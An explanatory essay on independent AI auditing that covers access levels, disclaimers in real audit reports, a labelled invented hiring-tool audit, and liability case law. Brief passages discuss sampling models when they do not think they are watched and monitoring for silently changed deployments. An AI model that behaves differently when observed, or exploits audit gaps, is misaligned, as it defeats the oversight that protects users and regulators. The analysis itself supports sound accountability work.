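In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, suggests that auditors sample the model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects in the same article that such sampling doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, so an auditor would want real usage records as well as artificial tests. Anthropic accepts a similar limit on its own automated audits, saying that a troubling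 transcript bears on real risk only if a similar situation could plausibly arise in use and the model would behave there as it did in the audit.

### Systems that change after the audit

An audit describes the system as it was when the auditor examined it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". The company may release a new version, connect the same model to more powerful tools, or offer the same system to different users, such as teenagers instead of engineers.

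Models sometimes change without any announcement. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns testers that a provider may serve a compressed or misconfigured version of a model, and that overall scores may not reveal it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors with enough access develop statistical "signatures" of the model they tested, so that they can check whether customers are getting the same one. They also want automatic monitoring of the product's behavior, a fresh review after a major release or a serious incident, and periodic assessments of things that change more slowly, such as governance.

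### Mistaking a part for the whole

Even an up-to-date and accurate finding can mislead if readers apply it too widely. Brundage and colleagues call this an **abstraction error**, which means judging a whole system or company from a part or a simplified version of it, and they describe four kinds. For example, an auditor might test a company's public chatbot thoroughly and find it well controlled, but that finding would not show that the company's other systems are well controlled too.

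**Portfolio blindness** occurs when an auditor examines only a company's most visible or best-behaved system, such as its public chatbot. The company may also have an internal version that can change its own code base, or a version with weaker safeguards adapted for one large customer. The finding about the public chatbot is true but provides little evidence about the other versions.

**Configuration drift** occurs when the setup in use differs from the one the auditor tested. For example, the auditor may have tested a chatbot on a trial server with a strict filter, while the company relaxed the filter for paying customers. The company can still truthfully say that the auditor tested "the same model", because the underlying model is identical in both places.

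The third error is to assume that safe parts make a safe whole, which the paper calls **non-compositional safety and security**. The chatbot may refuse to plan a cyberattack in a single conversation, but an agent built on the same model could carry one out through a long series of harmless-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model itself has worrying abilities.

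**Boundary mismatch** concerns security. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring, but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a poorly secured server. A thief who copied the weights could run its chatbot without the safeguards the auditor tested. At least two frontier companies have already lost AI research secrets to theft.

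Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This would catch more errors, but it requires far more access than most auditors get.

### How access decides what an auditor can conclude

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. Black-box access lets the tester send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view and lets the tester retrain the model. The table adds the documents and interviews an auditor needs for claims about the company.

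| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model, sometimes with filters off or its written reasoning visible | Which abilities and failures these prompts brought out |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | The same, with less random variation and better-targeted tests |
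| White-box | Examine all the internals and fine-tune the model | Whether an ability remains hidden after much stronger attempts to find it |
| Documents | Read internal test results, release checklists and incident records | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims, and whether its records match its policies |
| Staff interviews | Ask people in different teams how they make decisions | Whether the company works in practice as its documents describe |

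A failure is equally real whether an auditor finds it with black-box or white-box access. Deeper access matters mainly when the auditor finds nothing, because it rules out more of the ways a dangerous model could appear safe. Charnock and colleagues expect it to reduce false negatives, in which a dangerous ability exists but goes undetected. Even white-box access doesn't prove that an ability is absent, and it doesn't show how the company is run.

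The labels for levels of access are not entirely consistent. Charnock and colleagues count word probabilities as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include similar data in the black-box access of their lowest assurance level. A list of what the auditor received is more informative than a label. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR listed the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. That is generous black-box access with some information from the company, but the list doesn't include access to the model's internals.

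Auditors also need time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, whereas some outside reviews last more than 20 working days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and that a model with a large jump in ability would require more.

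The Frontier Model Forum cautions that documents describe a system's intended design, which may not be how it operates under stress. Chiodo argues that auditors can't get anything done with either a million documents or none, and that they primarily need access to people. Chiodo also argues that the audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Few audit teams could meet that standard at a frontier company, but a team without a security engineer, for example, can at least leave security out of its conclusion.

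### Who answers for the overall conclusion?

These are good reasons for caution, but they leave the company as the only party that reaches an overall conclusion about safety, and it has the most to gain from a favorable one. An evaluator reports test scores, an accountant reports procedures, and a consultant makes recommendations. If the company then releases the model and it causes a disaster, each of these outsiders can truthfully say that they never called it safe.

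A list of findings is also easier to ignore than a verdict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a global catastrophe, notes that other priorities may override accurate evaluation results, in which case evaluation can't ensure safety. An executive can describe 15 failures as minor, but would find it harder to dismiss an auditor's statement that the model was not safe to release.

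One option is for auditors to give **bounded conclusions**, which cover only what the evidence can support. Kaur gives the example of a model that passes a 520-prompt test without a failure. A laboratory could state with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 174 such prompts, whatever the kind of harm. It could not claim much more if the harm typically occurs once in 10,000 prompts, but if the typical rate is 1 in 100, the result is also good evidence that this model does better than average. An auditor who signed such a statement would be answerable for it. But a company could collect a dozen favorable bounded conclusions without anyone having examined its most serious risk.

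Auditors can also state **validity conditions**. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For the chatbot, the auditor might write that the conclusion applies to version 4.1, with the current filter and no web access. This would stop the company from using an old report to sell a new system, as long as somebody checks for changes.

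A more ambitious approach is the **safety case**, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company writes it, so the company has to commit to an overall conclusion. An outsider then checks the reasoning, as METR did with part of Anthropic's risk report. The Frontier Model Forum says reviewers look for flaws such as circular arguments, selective use of data, and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. It concedes that the result depends on the reviewer's expertise, and that reviewers who don't run their own tests will miss some kinds of attack.

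Safety cases seem the best of these answers, because they put the whole argument in one place and make clear that the company is responsible for the conclusion and the reviewer for the criticism. But they do not settle how much risk is acceptable. That depends on how people weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, and technical skill gives an auditor no special authority to decide that for everyone else.

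This is the argument for leaving the final decision to a regulator, who can set a tolerance for risk on the public's behalf and answer for it. Kaur calculates how much testing such a tolerance would require. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and begins with no view either way. To distinguish a model that fails once in 100 prompts from one that fails half as often, it would need 915 independent tests without a failure. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 it would need 9,204, and for 1 in 10,000 it would need 92,097, more than 40 times as many as in the largest suite in Kaur's comparison. For the rarest and worst failures, Kaur thinks regulators should stop asking for bigger tests and require other kinds of evidence.

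## What do the standard disclaimers say, and what do they leave out?

An auditor who stops short of a verdict usually explains the limits of the work in a disclaimer. Some disclaimers appear in the report, where readers can see them, and others only in the contract with the client. Most have a sensible purpose, but they often blur three kinds of limit:

- A **limit of knowledge** is something the auditor could not have found out. For example, nobody can be sure how a hiring program will treat next year's applicants.
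- A **limit of scope** is something the auditor could have examined but didn't, often because the client didn't ask. The auditor might have compared men with women but not younger applicants with older ones.
- A **limit of liability** settles who pays if the auditor is wrong. It has no bearing on whether the findings are true.

If more time, money or access would have removed a limit, it is a limit of scope rather than knowledge, even if the disclaimer describes it in technical terms.

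The accounting firm EY blurred the two when it audited Google's app store, Google Play, under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest online platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. In the report, which Google (2025) published with the contract, EY says it examined only some aspects of some of the store's algorithms, which is a limit of scope. EY then warns that algorithms may malfunction or reproduce their programmers' biases, and adds, "Accordingly, we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on their design, operation or monitoring. But algorithms can be tested for bias, and the risk of bias is a reason to test them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, calls the same wording in an earlier EY audit a "white flag".

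The European Commission requires these audits to give reasonable assurance, and EY gave it on most of Google Play's legal duties. EY could be confident about compliance but not about the algorithms partly because some of the duties concern what a platform discloses. When EY audited YouTube, for example, it checked that the main parameters of the recommendation system matched the company's public description, which can be accurate even if the system is harmful.

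### Clauses about the work

Some providers refuse to give an opinion. Techné AI, a small compliance adviser, states that it does not issue formal assurance reports under the American accountants' standards, which stops clients from mistaking its advice for an audit. UMMRO is less consistent. It sells audit reports with "risk grades" for $499 each, but denies that they are "legal advice, compliance certification, regulatory guidance, or security assurance". A grade is a judgement, and buyers will probably treat it as one. A provider that gives no opinion should explain why. Readers need not worry much if the client didn't ask for one, but they should if the auditor looked and found too little evidence to form one.

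Auditors also disclaim responsibility for what the client tells them. BSI, a British standards and certification body, certifies how companies manage AI. Under *ISO 42001 Certification* (2025), the contract terms of its Dutch arm, BSI "will not investigate nor confirm the truth, accuracy or completeness" of the client's information. This is less alarming than it sounds, because no auditor can detect every forged record and the same contract gives BSI access to the client's models, source code and data. But someone who sees only the certificate can't tell what BSI's assessors looked at themselves.

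ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) is clearer about what the auditor took on trust. ORCAA, a consultancy that audits algorithms, examined hiring assessments sold by HireVue. It disclosed that it had taken HireVue's word on whether the company had made the improvements it listed, and on data security, which ORCAA said was outside its expertise. Auditors could give readers most of the missing information by marking each fact as something they observed, recalculated or heard from the company.

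No auditor can test every version and setting of a product, so most reports name the ones they cover. *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), by the auditing firm BABL AI, covers an Eightfold AI program that scores how well candidates match a job. Customers can calibrate the program to a job's requirements, but the test used no specific calibration. An employer that calibrates it can't tell from the report whether the results still apply, and would need results for a few common calibrations to judge. Job applicants may learn even less. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026), a public notice about the accounting firm's own recruitment, names neither the tool nor the auditor.

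Auditors limit their findings to a date because the fee covers one examination, not indefinite monitoring. EY's contract with Google goes further. EY "shall not be required to update any final Deliverable" in light of anything it learns after delivery, so it could discover a month later that a finding no longer held and have no duty under that clause to correct it. The date of the data also matters, because the data are often much older than the report. BABL AI's report on Eightfold is from March 2025, but the data go back to January 2023. The best fix would be to include validity conditions, which list the changes that would make a finding lapse.

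Auditors who aren't lawyers can reasonably state that their reports are not legal advice. Holistic AI (2022), an auditing company, included this disclaimer in a guide to New York City's law on hiring software and told readers to consult their own attorneys. Kaizen AI Lab, a small assessment vendor, excludes liability if a client relies on its results for compliance decisions without separate legal review. The disclaimer causes more difficulty when the audit criteria come from the law. Holznagel argues that an auditor who won't interpret the law ends up checking whether a company has followed its own interpretation.

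The Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users communicate with them "rapidly". For Google Play, Google's benchmark counted this requirement as met if the steps for sending a message didn't hinder users from submitting it. The benchmark didn't cover how soon anyone replies. EY found that the store complied. EY also published the benchmark, so readers can dispute it.

### Clauses about who may use the report

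The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their audits, but the auditors try to limit who uses them. The accounting firm BDO writes in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), its audit of the social network X, that the report is for X and its regulators and should not be "used by anyone else". BDO accepts responsibility only to X. In its report on Google Play, EY specifically tells the store's users not to use the report, although the law exists largely to protect them.

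Restricting a report's use guards against misunderstanding by people who don't know what the auditor agreed to do. Refusing responsibility is meant to protect the auditor from claims by an unlimited number of strangers, though a court may not enforce it. Neither disclaimer makes the facts in the report less true, so outsiders can still learn from them, but they have no promise that the auditor had their needs in mind. An auditor could restore some of that assurance by naming the groups who may rely on the report and the decisions it is suitable for.

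Vendors sometimes add a disclaimer of their own. In one of Law Insider's *Responsible AI Sample Clauses*, the vendor promises its customers an annual independent bias audit. The customer must acknowledge that the audits are "for illustrative purposes using test data" and that the vendor doesn't warrant the results as fit for any particular use. If the customer also accepts the auditor's disclaimer, neither the auditor nor the vendor vouches for the report.

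Confidentiality protects trade secrets, security details and applicants' personal data, and encourages staff to speak frankly. But it also lets companies choose which reports the public sees. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) found that non-disclosure agreements almost always covered algorithm audits. Viventium (2026), which sells human-resources software, reserved the "sole discretion" to decide which compliance materials, such as testing summaries, it makes available to customers.

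Suppose a biased program has a 20% chance of passing any one audit. If the vendor secretly commissions five independent audits, the chance that the program passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The vendor could then publish only a passing report. To prevent this, auditors could register each engagement publicly before starting, so that readers would know how many reports they hadn't seen.

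Liability caps limit what a client can recover from the auditor. EY's cap is the fees Google paid in the preceding 12 months for the services that caused the loss, though it doesn't apply to fraud or willful misconduct. BSI's cap is one year's fees. Such caps also appear outside auditing. Accenture's *G-Cloud 15 Terms & Conditions* (2026), its general terms for the British public sector, contain a similar one. There is a good reason for these caps, since a mistake in a $50,000 audit could contribute to a $20 million loss, and few firms would take that risk for that fee. But if the cap equals the fee, the client could recover only 0.25% of that loss.

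Indemnities shift costs from the auditor to the client. Google has agreed to pay EY's losses and legal costs if Google shares EY's report and an outsider sues EY as a result. BSI's clients make a similar promise. The auditor therefore has less to lose from a mistake that harms outsiders. Publishing the cap and the indemnity would let outsiders take this into account. Google published its contract with EY, but the page for X's agreement with BDO contains only the word "confidential".

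### What disclaimers usually omit

A reader cannot learn from the clauses above how the auditor and the company arrived at the report. Six facts would help, but disclaimers rarely include them all.

- **Who set the scope.** The accounting firm Sensiba invites its clients to define "exactly what aspects of their AI they want tested". There is nothing wrong with this if readers know about it. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria, also lets the company define the target, but ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) requires it to justify what it leaves out and forbids a definition likely to mislead outsiders.
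- **What the auditor requested and the company refused.** "We reviewed the documents provided" could describe full cooperation or the few files left after a long argument. The EU's template for platform audits does better, by asking auditors to explain anything they could not audit.
- **What the auditor dropped.** BABL AI disclosed that its gender results for Eightfold omit 53.2 million applications of unknown gender and cover only 21.5 million. PwC removed incomplete applications and those flagged for manual review, but its notice doesn't give the number removed for each reason. This could matter, because ORCAA's audit led to the discovery that HireVue's system flagged candidates for human review at different rates across ethnic groups.
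- **How much the company paid.** BABL AI writes that "the payment of fees is unrelated to the decision rendered", and BDO confirms that its fee did not depend on the outcome. Neither gives an amount. Google blacked out EY's fee but labelled the redaction, so readers at least know what is missing.
- **Whether the company could edit the text.** A company may reasonably check a draft for factual errors or trade secrets, but a right to change the findings would be much more serious. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup of declining audits when companies demanded to review them before publication. Some AI developers have negotiated redaction rights over evaluators' reports.
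- **What would make the finding expire.** A date is no substitute for validity conditions.

Most of these would take a sentence or two to disclose. If a company considers the answers confidential, it could let the auditor say so, which would still tell readers more than omitting the subject.

### A worked example: a hiring-tool report

The short report below is invented, but most of its clauses resemble the real ones above. It uses the **impact ratio**, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under American guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

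> **Independent bias audit of a résumé-screening program, version 3.2.** The Vendor engaged us to compare how often the program selects men and women. We did not examine race, age, disability or any other characteristic. The Vendor gave us records of 40,000 applications to 12 employers in 2025, and we did not verify that they were accurate or complete. We left out 22,000 applications that did not record the applicant's sex. Of the rest, the program selected 4,500 of 9,000 men (50%) and 3,960 of 9,000 women (44%), an impact ratio of 0.88. These results are for the default pass mark, which employers can change. Our findings describe version 3.2 on 31 January 2026, and we have no obligation to update them. We give no opinion on whether the program is fair, accurate or lawful, and nothing in this report is legal advice. This report is solely for the Vendor's use, and we accept no responsibility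 to anyone else. The Vendor may publish it only in full, and our liability will not exceed our fee.

| Clause | A job applicant could infer | An employer could infer | A regulator could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sex only (scope) | Bias by race, age or disability remains possible | This report is not enough in New York City, where the law also requires results by race | Someone decided to leave out the rest, and the contract may show who |
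| 2. Unverified records (scope) | The result depends on the vendor's honesty | Its own applicants may not be among the 40,000 | It needs the original records to check the count |
| 3. Impact ratio of 0.88 (a finding, with missing data) | Women passed less often, but this doesn't explain any one rejection | The ratio is above 0.8 for the applications counted | The missing 55% could change the result |
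| 4. Default pass mark (scope) | The result may not hold at the employer's pass mark | It should test the pass mark it uses | Employers with strict pass marks deserve a closer look |
| 5. One version and date (scope for later versions, knowledge for the future) | A later version may have scored the application | It should ask which version it has now | The release history will show whether the finding is out of date |
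| 6. No opinion or legal advice (scope) | Nobody has vouched for the program's fairness | It still needs a lawyer | It must reach its own conclusion |
| 7. Vendor's use only (liability) | The figures are still informative, but the auditor offers no compensation | The same, unless the auditor agrees in writing to let it rely on the report | The clause offers no reason to ignore the figures |
| 8. Publication and cap (scope of disclosure, liability) | The text should be complete, but less favorable reports may exist | It should ask for earlier reports | The auditor had little money at stake |

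The clause on missing records matters because those records could lower the impact ratio. Suppose half the 22,000 missing applicants were women, and the program selected 50% of the missing men but only 36% of the missing women. Overall, it would then have selected 10,000 of 20,000 men and 7,920 of 20,000 women, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.79. The report doesn't rule this out. The auditor could have narrowed the possibilities by publishing the selection rate among the missing applicants, which doesn't require knowing their sex.

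The pass mark could also change the result. If men's and women's scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread, the pass rates of 50% and 44% imply that the average woman scored about 0.15 standard deviations below the average man. With the same program and applicants, if an employer raised the pass mark until only 10% of men passed, about 7.6% of women would pass, and the impact ratio would drop to 0.76. The same gap in average scores produces a lower ratio when the pass mark is higher, so a result at a lenient default could falsely reassure an employer with 200 applicants and two vacancies.

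A New York employer would also need to know whether it was one of the 12 that supplied data. DCWP, the city agency that enforces the hiring law, lets an employer rely on an audit of several employers' data only if the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The law firm DLA Piper therefore tells employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies (*Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

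### How a narrow finding becomes a claim of safety

The vendor's marketing team could turn this report into a claim of safety in three edits:

1. "The program's impact ratio is above 0.8." This is accurate for the applications counted, but it omits the missing records and the default pass mark.
2. "Independent auditors found no evidence of bias." The auditors found that the program selected women less often, and gave no opinion on whether that was fair.
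3. "Our hiring AI is independently audited, safe and fair." The subject is now every version of the program, used by any employer on any applicant.

ORCAA wrote in its report on HireVue that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also warned that this "was not a comprehensive audit" and that the use it had examined was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. It listed score gaps between demographic groups as a key fairness risk. HireVue (2021) quoted the first statement in its press release, called the assessment "a representative use case", and left out the warnings.

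HireVue had a partial defense. The release identified the assessment as one for early-career candidates and linked to the full report. The company's chief data scientist told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, could have said whether ORCAA agreed, but she told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

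A more recent example is pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary for job applicants of a July 2025 audit of game-based hiring tests sold by Harver. It states that the annual audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant" and that the tools are "fair and unbiased". In the attached report, the auditor, BABL AI, writes that it "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'". BABL AI also declined to decide whether New York's hiring law covers the tests, and did not examine the law's other requirements, such as notifying candidates. Harver conducted the bias testing, which covered race and gender but not age or disability.

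The results were good, with every impact ratio in the main tables above 0.9. But the auditor's "PASS" depended on whether Harver's testing and documentation met the audit criteria, which don't require any particular ratio. If a group's ratio falls below 0.8, the company must provide a justification based on the possible causes. A tool could therefore pass with a ratio labeled "potential adverse impact" in the summary.

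Auditors have some power to prevent this. BSI lets clients share its reports only in full, and may withdraw a certificate if a client uses BSI's services in a misleading way. Under separate terms for internal audits, BSI may also tell relevant third parties that a report is no longer valid. But an auditor embarrasses a paying client if it uses these powers publicly. A press release can also mislead even when it links to the full report.

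It would be easier to write findings that are hard to quote misleadingly. The auditor in the invented example could have stated the conditions and the result in one sentence: "At the default pass mark, among the 45% of applications that recorded the applicant's sex, version 3.2 selected women 88% as often as men."

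## Can an auditor be held liable despite a disclaimer?

An auditor can sometimes be liable despite a disclaimer. A disclaimer protects the auditor most reliably against the client who agreed to it, and less reliably against outsiders, whose rights depend on the country, the kind of harm, and what the auditor knew about them. No court appears to have decided whether an AI auditor must compensate people who relied on its report, so the best guides are cases about accountants, rating agencies and product certifiers.

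### Two routes to liability

A client can sue an auditor for breach of contract if, for example, it pays for 1,000 test prompts and the auditor runs only 600. The contract can also narrow the work and cap the damages, as EY's contract with Google did. Courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, though not to excuse fraud.

An outsider has no contract with the auditor, so they usually have to sue for negligence. They must show that the auditor owed them a duty of care, was careless, and caused their loss. If the claim is about a careless false statement, known as negligent misrepresentation, they must also show that they reasonably relied on it. A disclaimer can defeat the claim by suggesting that the auditor never accepted responsibility to outsiders, or by making reliance on the report look less reasonable.

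Whether a disclaimer prevents liability depends heavily on the circumstances, as two English cases show. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), a bank gave a favorable credit reference "without responsibility". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that these words protected the bank from liability to an advertising agency that had relied on the reference. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a mortgage lender hired a surveyor to value a house. The surveyor missed that a chimney had lost its support, and the chimney later fell through the roof. The surveyor had disclaimed liability to the buyer, but the Lords found the disclaimer unreasonable under a 1977 statute, partly because the buyer had paid for the valuation and buyers of modest houses rarely commission a second one.

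### Who may rely on a report?

American courts have worried since *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) that auditors could be liable to almost anyone. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified a rubber importer's accounts and supplied 32 numbered copies. The accounts showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares, which had relied on the accounts to lend the importer money, sued the accountants. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim because Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a new trial for fraud, reasoning that accountants who claim knowledge they don't have may be deceiving their readers.

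Many American states now let more outsiders recover losses, following section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1977 summary of American law. Under this rule, a professional who carelessly supplies false information for business decisions may be liable to a limited group of people. The professional must intend to guide that group or know that the client will pass the information to it, but needn't know anyone's name. Someone with a public duty to provide information may be liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect. This could matter for legally required AI audits, though a court would first have to decide whether the duty falls on the auditor or only on the company.

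In England, an auditor's liability depends largely on the purpose of the audit. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), a company took over an electronics firm whose audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million. It alleged that the firm had actually lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the buyer no duty, even though it already owned some of the shares. The law required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the firm's managers, not so that investors could decide whether to buy.

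Australian courts went further in the Bathurst litigation. From late 2006, a group of local councils bought complex securities created by the bank ABN AMRO, and lost more than 90% of their money. The bank had paid the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P), which gave the securities its highest rating, AAA. S&P warned readers that its ratings were opinions and not recommendations to invest. The Federal Court nevertheless held S&P liable in 2012, and an appeal court agreed in 2014. S&P knew that investors would rely on the rating, and the councils had no practical way to check it. Cardozo's worry had less force here because only buyers of these securities could claim, and their losses could not exceed what they had invested.

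Under these rules, an employer might have a claim over the hypothetical résumé-screening report, even though its disclaimer reserved it for the vendor. The employer would probably lose under *Ultramares*. It would have a better chance under section 552 because the auditor let the vendor publish the report and must have expected employers to read it, although the disclaimer would count against the claim. In England, the outcome would depend largely on whether the auditor meant the report to help employers choose software. A rejected job applicant who never saw the report couldn't claim to have relied on it, and would need to show that the auditor had a duty to protect applicants even without reliance.

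### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Patients made a similar argument in the litigation over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its **notified body**, a private organization that EU governments approve to check products such as medical devices. TÜV assessed PIP's quality control system for design and manufacturing, and examined the design file for the implants. PIP needed TÜV's approval to put the CE mark on the implants.

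The design file specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. From October 2002, PIP used a different, unauthorized gel and hid this during TÜV's audits. The Court of Justice of the European Union notes in *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. According to the German court that referred the case, TÜV never consulted PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

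French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The authorities advised women to have the implants removed because the gel could cause inflammation and the implants might rupture early. A French court later convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud. But PIP was insolvent and could not compensate thousands of patients, so many of them sued TÜV.

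Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 and argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the switch. Two German courts rejected the claim. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV's contract was with PIP, and that extending it to patients would make TÜV's liability limitless, much as Cardozo had feared. It also found TÜV not at fault because announced visits were enough if nothing looked suspicious.

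Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what European law required. The EU court replied that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. It also held that the certification procedure existed to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could claim compensation. Palmer and Campbell (2017) write in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court "bats the question" of direct liability back to national courts. Schmitt lost in the German court later that year.

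French courts disagreed with one another for longer. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reports that TÜV paid €5.8 million to about 1,700 women while it appealed. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris.

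In February 2021, the Aix court ruled against TÜV in a separate group of cases. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) explains that TÜV should have compared PIP's gel purchases with the number of implants it made. The court accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, about €40 million in total, with medical assessments to follow. It rejected 6,205 claims because the documents did not show that the women had the model TÜV had certified. Three months later, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV liable, but only for a limited period.

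TÜV appealed, and the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) sets out TÜV's defense. The company said it only had to check samples of PIP's work unless it already knew of warning signs. PIP's reported rupture rate, about 0.04%, had been in line with other manufacturers' until late 2009. Comparing gel purchases with production would also have meant separating one gel from many other materials and allowing for existing stocks.

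The court was unpersuaded because TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department's accounts. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. The court considered this an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. But it overturned part of the Aix judgment, which had held TÜV responsible from April 2001. The fraud began only in late 2002, and by the Aix court's reasoning TÜV should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. On the same day, the Cour de cassation partly overturned the Paris judgment in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023).

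A limited scope protected TÜV only until its auditors had contradictory evidence. For the same reason, an AI auditor hired only to test refusals should not assume that it can ignore company logs showing serious harm. This rule could also reward auditors for examining fewer records, since the German account that TÜV never consulted the business records helped its defense, while the French finding that its auditors had checked the purchasing accounts damaged it. A law can reduce this incentive by specifying the records that every auditor must examine.

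### A privacy seal without the promised checks

A regulator may be able to punish a certifier for a misleading certification even if no customer can prove a loss. TRUSTe awarded privacy seals to websites and said it reviewed the companies every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013, and had let clients describe it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company.

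TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its reviews. The FTC didn't need to show that TRUSTe had missed a privacy violation, because the complaint was about what TRUSTe had told the public. An AI certifier that advertises quarterly tests and doesn't run them could face the same complaint. A disclaimer in its fine print would be a poor defense, since the FTC judges an advertisement's overall impression. The penalty was small, though, at less than $200 for each missed review.

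### What recent AI laws and bills propose

American legislators have begun to write special rules for **independent verification organizations** (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI systems. Some proposals protect the IVO from lawsuits, while others help the company whose system it has verified.

The US House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) would give a licensed IVO immunity if a catastrophic risk came about from a frontier model it had audited. The immunity would cover all claims for the resulting losses, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. Victims would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had a chance to seek dismissal. An IVO that had followed the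 rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

The draft takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and still contains a stray reference to a "covered countermeasure". Neither negligence nor recklessness meets that definition, so an AI auditor that overlooked something as obvious as PIP's missing gel purchases would probably be immune. If a cyberattack caused $10 billion in damage but injured nobody, victims could recover nothing from the IVO even if it had lied deliberately. The draft's provisions on IVOs also lack the separate compensation fund that the vaccine law provides for serious injuries.

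The draft would impose requirements on IVOs in return. An IVO's lead partner would have to sign an opinion on whether the developer's response to the IVO's recommendations was enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Few auditors now give such an opinion, and fewer would if one mistake could bankrupt them. The government could also revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified proved insufficiently safe. But the draft sets fines only for developers. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.

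The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets a company whose model has caused injury or property damage show a court, in its defense, that an approved IVO had verified it. The verification must cover the specific harm. The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. It can't use the verification against the state's attorney general or other state agencies.

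Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, calls this "evidentiary support" a "meaningful market incentive" for companies to seek verification. The incentive may be modest, because the law doesn't require a court to conclude that a verified company was careful, and courts might well have admitted some of this evidence anyway. The section doesn't give IVOs immunity, so they could still face lawsuits under ordinary law. It takes effect in October 2027, which leaves little time for cases before the pilot program ends in March 2031.

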